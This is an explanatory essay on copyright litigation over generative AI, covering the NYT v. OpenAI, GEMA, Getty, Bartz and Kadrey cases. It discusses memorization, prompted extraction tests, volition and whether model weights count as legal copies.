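In the United States, a copyright owner must prove that the defendant copied protected expression, which excludes facts, ideas and style. Owners usually do this by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The copying may still be lawful as fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

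### Why plaintiffs write their own prompts

Some early plaintiffs tried to prove infringement without pointing to particular outputs. They argued that a model, or everything it writes, infringes simply because the developer trained it on their work. US courts have largely rejected this argument. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite a 2023 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* in which the court called one version of it "nonsensical". Plaintiffs who complain about outputs need to identify specific outputs that resemble their work. Users' conversations are private, so plaintiffs usually have to write the prompts themselves.

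In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI in New York, refused to dismiss a claim by book authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights. Stein relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The plaintiffs had submitted these outputs when they opposed OpenAI's motion to dismiss, not with their complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

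The ruling only allowed the claim to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Stein did not have to decide how often ChatGPT produces such text or whether an ordinary user would see it.

OpenAI had compared the outputs about Martin's novels to summaries of news articles, which Stein had earlier found too different from the originals to infringe. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a factual news report gets "thin" protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copying, while a novel gets "thick" protection, which can extend to its characters and plot. A search for long exact matches is therefore a reasonable test for copied news articles, but it can miss a paraphrase that infringes a novel.

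### The "adversarial use" defence

The *New York Times* obtained the copies in its complaint by prompting the model with passages from its own articles. One output reproduced hundreds of words of an investigation into New York's taxi industry, with only scattered changes.

OpenAI said that the *Times* had either told the model to copy or picked its examples from many attempts. It called this misuse and described such prompts as adversarial, meaning written to make the system misbehave. On this view, the newspaper caused the copying and ordinary users would not see it. Anthropic made a similar argument when music publishers sued it over song lyrics, arguing that normal people would not use an advanced AI model to find lyrics that are free on many websites.

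Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that even a hostile user can extract only what the model has memorized. The *Times* typed in part of each article, and Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the rest was already in the model. They also say that the line between adversarial and typical use is unstable, and that developers can anticipate some attempts at extraction and guard against them, for example by limiting the length of prompts or checking outputs against a database of copyrighted works.

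The two sides are addressing different claims, one about what the model stores and the other about how people ordinarily use it. The newspaper's prompts provide almost no evidence of how often readers use ChatGPT in place of a subscription, and that frequency matters for fair use and for the size of any damages.

The defence also made ordinary conversations important evidence, and OpenAI fought the order to hand over 20 million of them. OpenAI (2025) argued in November that the order was disproportionate because, by the publishers' own estimate, very few of the conversations might support their case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for users' privacy a pretext for withholding evidence. OpenAI's expert found 24 copies in the same conversations, which OpenAI now uses to show that copying is rare.

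### Who makes the copy

Under copyright law, the party that makes an infringing copy is directly liable, even without knowing that the copy infringes. A party that helps may be liable for contributory infringement, which requires at least that the helper knew what the other party was doing. The company's liability for a prompted copy therefore depends partly on whether the company or the user made it.

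In negligence law, a later deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation and relieve the first party of responsibility. US copyright law has a related requirement called volition. A direct infringer must have done something that amounts to making the copy, so owning a machine that other people use for copying is not enough.

Haviv and colleagues rely on three cases about volition. The most relevant is *Cablevision* (2008), in which a cable company let customers record programmes on its central computers. The appeals court held that the customers made the recordings, because they chose the programmes and pressed the button, while the company's system carried out their commands automatically. The other two cases, *Netcom* and *CoStar*, protected internet companies whose systems had copied material automatically at their users' request. *Cablevision* is particularly important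 in the OpenAI litigation because the court that decided it hears appeals from New York's federal courts.

Like Cablevision's customers, a chatbot user gives the command that produces the copy, and one who pastes in half an article has also chosen the article. But the comparison is incomplete, as Haviv and colleagues partly acknowledge when they write that generative models "are not recording machines". Cablevision's customers selected a programme from a broadcast, whereas a chatbot user can get the rest of an article only because the developer had already trained the model on that text or a copy of it.

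AI companies also cite *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film companies sued Sony because people used its video recorders to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment has substantial lawful uses. Microsoft has told the court that copyright law is no more an obstacle to language models than it was to the video recorder.

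Cooper and Grimmelmann give two reasons why this comparison may fail. First, *Sony* protects companies accused of helping others to infringe, not companies that make copies themselves. If a model that has memorized an article counts as a copy of it, the developer made that copy during training and *Sony* offers no protection. Second, a video recorder works equally well on every programme, while a model can reproduce only some works, and its training, not the user, determines which ones.

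The prompt and the training can both be but-for causes of an output. The volition rule instead concerns whose conduct counts as making the copy, so a court could find the user alone directly liable without rejecting any of the experimental evidence that the model had memorized the text.

### Song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled on this question for OpenAI's models. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics in short, plain prompts, and ChatGPT reproduced them in full or in large part.

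The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its users produced the outputs and were responsible for them. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, designed and trained the models, and run the service, while the simple prompts had not determined the content of the outputs. It also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, since the lyrics were too long and complex for the outputs to match them by coincidence.

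A researcher would reason in much the same way. A song's title supplies only a few words, so almost all the wording of the lyrics must come from elsewhere. The plain prompts also made it hard for OpenAI to blame an unusual user. The case is weaker authority for a prompt that contains several paragraphs of the target, because the user then does much more to determine the output.

The ruling applies German and EU law, and Lemley and Cooper describe it as under appeal.

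### Photographs in London

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs but still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy. The judge rejected this argument, finding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

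Getty also complained that the model put versions of its watermarks on generated images, and it won a limited victory for trademark infringement by early versions of the model. Stability AI, the model's developer, argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, but the judge held Stability responsible because it controlled the images used in training. The London and Munich courts disagreed about whether the model was a copy, but both refused to shift responsibility for the outputs to the user.

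The prompts still mattered as evidence. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty obtained watermarks with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of its own captions, and the court acknowledged that relying on such outside information limits what a test can show. A Getty caption is similar to the prefix in a text extraction test. The developer trained the model on pictures paired with captions, so a prompt worded like a Getty caption makes a Getty-style picture more likely. Few users would write such prompts without a caption to copy.

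The London ruling is consistent with Stable Diffusion having memorized some images. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers prompted version 1.4 with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a slightly grainy copy of a photograph of her from the training data. Countless portraits could fit a name, so the prompt cannot explain why the model produced that one. The London judge had to decide the case that Getty presented, and Lemley and Cooper note that the evidence, the type of model and the law all differed from those in Munich.

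### Missing outputs in two Californian cases

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. In both cases, the lack of copied outputs helped the company.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed for the ruling that the model had memorized their works, but noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text. He said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The ruling therefore does not address what a determined tester could have extracted from Claude.

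In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the company's Llama models repeat their training data, and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter.

An exact match of 50 tokens, the usual minimum in extraction research, could be strong evidence that a model stored the text, yet be far too short to replace a book. Chhabria was considering harm to the market for the books, so the passages' short length counted in Meta's favour whether or not the model had memorized them.

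An experiment also suggests that Llama had memorized little of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the first named plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. Lemley and Cooper used a method similar to the one that had reproduced the first Harry Potter novel. Llama supplied the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt, but then wrote its own story. It had evidently learned something about the book, but thousands of further attempts extracted no significant part of the text.

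The ruling on the plaintiffs' books does not extend to every book in Llama's training data. The Harry Potter novel was not one of the works in dispute, and an author whose book Llama can reproduce at length would have much stronger evidence.

### When a memorized text counts as a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. US law defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the help of a machine. A disc, for example, is a copy of a film because a player can recover the film from it. If a model is also a copy, its developer may have infringed before anyone enters a prompt, and whether ordinary users ever see the text would matter mainly to defences and damages.

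Haviv and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, accept that a model contains information about its training data but deny that this makes it a copy. They compare it to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to. The file contains all the information in the original, but they argue it is not a copy because nobody can retrieve the work. A PDF reader opens any PDF in the same way, while a person extracting a book from a model often has to know some of the text already. They also note that scientists have used brain scans to reconstruct pictures people were looking at, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of each picture.

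Lemley and Cooper answer that the brain-scan comparison omits an important difference. A separate system, trained on other pictures, turns the scan into an image and fills in what is missing. In an extraction test, the model under study produces the text itself, and a sound procedure rules out the prompt as the source. The prompt affects whether we can observe the memorized text but does not put that text in the model.

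This is a good answer to the claim that a tester's knowledge creates the result, and matched controls can support it. It does not fully answer the point about the encrypted file, because proving that information is in the weights does not settle how easy it must be to retrieve before it legally counts as a copy.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. They contrast a file system, which needs only a file's name to return its contents, with Microsoft Word, which can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types the whole play. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because it reliably produces the rest of the book when given a short opening.

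Lemley and Cooper reach a different conclusion about a text that appears only once in about a thousand attempts. They tentatively conclude that it is memorized in the technical sense but probably not a copy in the legal sense. The other 999 outputs were not in the model before the software generated them, so it seems odd to say that the infringing one was. They compare the outputs to the planets in the video game *No Man's Sky*, which the software generates when a player arrives. However, the memorized text may have a probability of 0.1 percent when each of the others has a probability of 0.000001 percent, so it is clearly different from them.

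They acknowledge that the test is awkward because the same weights could seem to contain a copy or not, depending on how the tester's software chooses its output. For example, beam search may return a continuation with a probability of only 0.1 percent on every run if it is still the most likely one. The answer could also change when researchers discover a better extraction method, even if the model stays the same.

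If a model contains a copy of a work, that copy can infringe even if nobody ever sees it. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights would be making another copy of every work it contains, so developers who share their models could face more claims than those who keep them private. A court could also order a company to destroy an infringing model, as the *Times* has requested. But a court could instead find that training and storage were both fair use, or that a copy that is very hard to retrieve is too trivial to count.

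Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on outputs, and Haviv and colleagues also want to judge infringement by outputs. The two groups disagree mainly about whether US law already works that way. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but reported having no clients as of July 2026.

Judging outputs alone would still leave prompts relevant. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report what a tester knew beforehand, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether similar text would appear without access to the original. Matched controls and retrained models are designed to answer the last question.

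### What Judge Stein has been asked to decide

In September 2026, both sides in the New York litigation asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on fair use and related claims. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that Stein had not ruled and had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

OpenAI argues in its motion against the news publishers that training was fair use and that rare copying does not change this. It cites the 2015 Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books and show short extracts in search results. The plaintiffs' experts in that case recovered 16 percent of a book. In the OpenAI litigation, the publishers' experts could partly extract only a few articles, and from those they recovered an average of less than 4.4 percent of the text.

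This argument uses forced extraction as an upper limit. If experts with special access can recover so little, ordinary users should get even less. That is reasonable for estimating the effect on the publishers' market, but the average can be low even if the model reproduces a few articles at length. OpenAI's own expert ran more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and obtained 2.3 percent of the text on average. The model could have reproduced a sentence or two from each article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the others.

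Stein may rule on these motions without deciding who is responsible for a prompted copy. OpenAI says any claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis, and the publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors. A decision that training was fair use could therefore leave open whether the *Times* or OpenAI made the copies in the complaint.

The motions also concern articles that ChatGPT fetches from the web, and a passage copied from a fetched article is not evidence of memorization. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The user is even less plausible as the sole cause here, since someone who asks about the news may have supplied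 none of the article's text.

### Whether a court should hear the evidence

A US judge may have to decide whether an expert can present a prompting experiment at trial. Federal rules require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge does not have to agree with the expert's conclusion to admit the testimony.

In 2026, lawyers in a Californian case argued over an expert witness's use of a language model as a judge. Authors had brought the case over language models from Mosaic, a company owned by Databricks, and their expert had concluded that a model memorized their works and styles. The defendants said that prompting ChatGPT and repeating its answers about memorization did not make the witness an expert, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). In August, the authors replied that their witness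 knew how developers train and use language models, and that using one as a judge was no reason to exclude the testimony, as Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports.

The two sides describe the method differently, and its value depends on which description is right. ChatGPT cannot inspect another model's weights, so its opinion about what that model has memorized is very weak evidence. Using a chatbot to compare outputs with passages from a book is more defensible, because people can check a sample of its decisions and measure its errors. "Styles" are a separate problem, because copyright does not protect a style and a model can imitate one without having memorized any particular passage.

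Testing the chatbot on similar books that the model had never seen could resolve much of the objection. The judge would have a good reason to exclude the chatbot's findings if it also reported memorization for many of those books. If it almost never did, the defendants would need a stronger objection than the use of AI.
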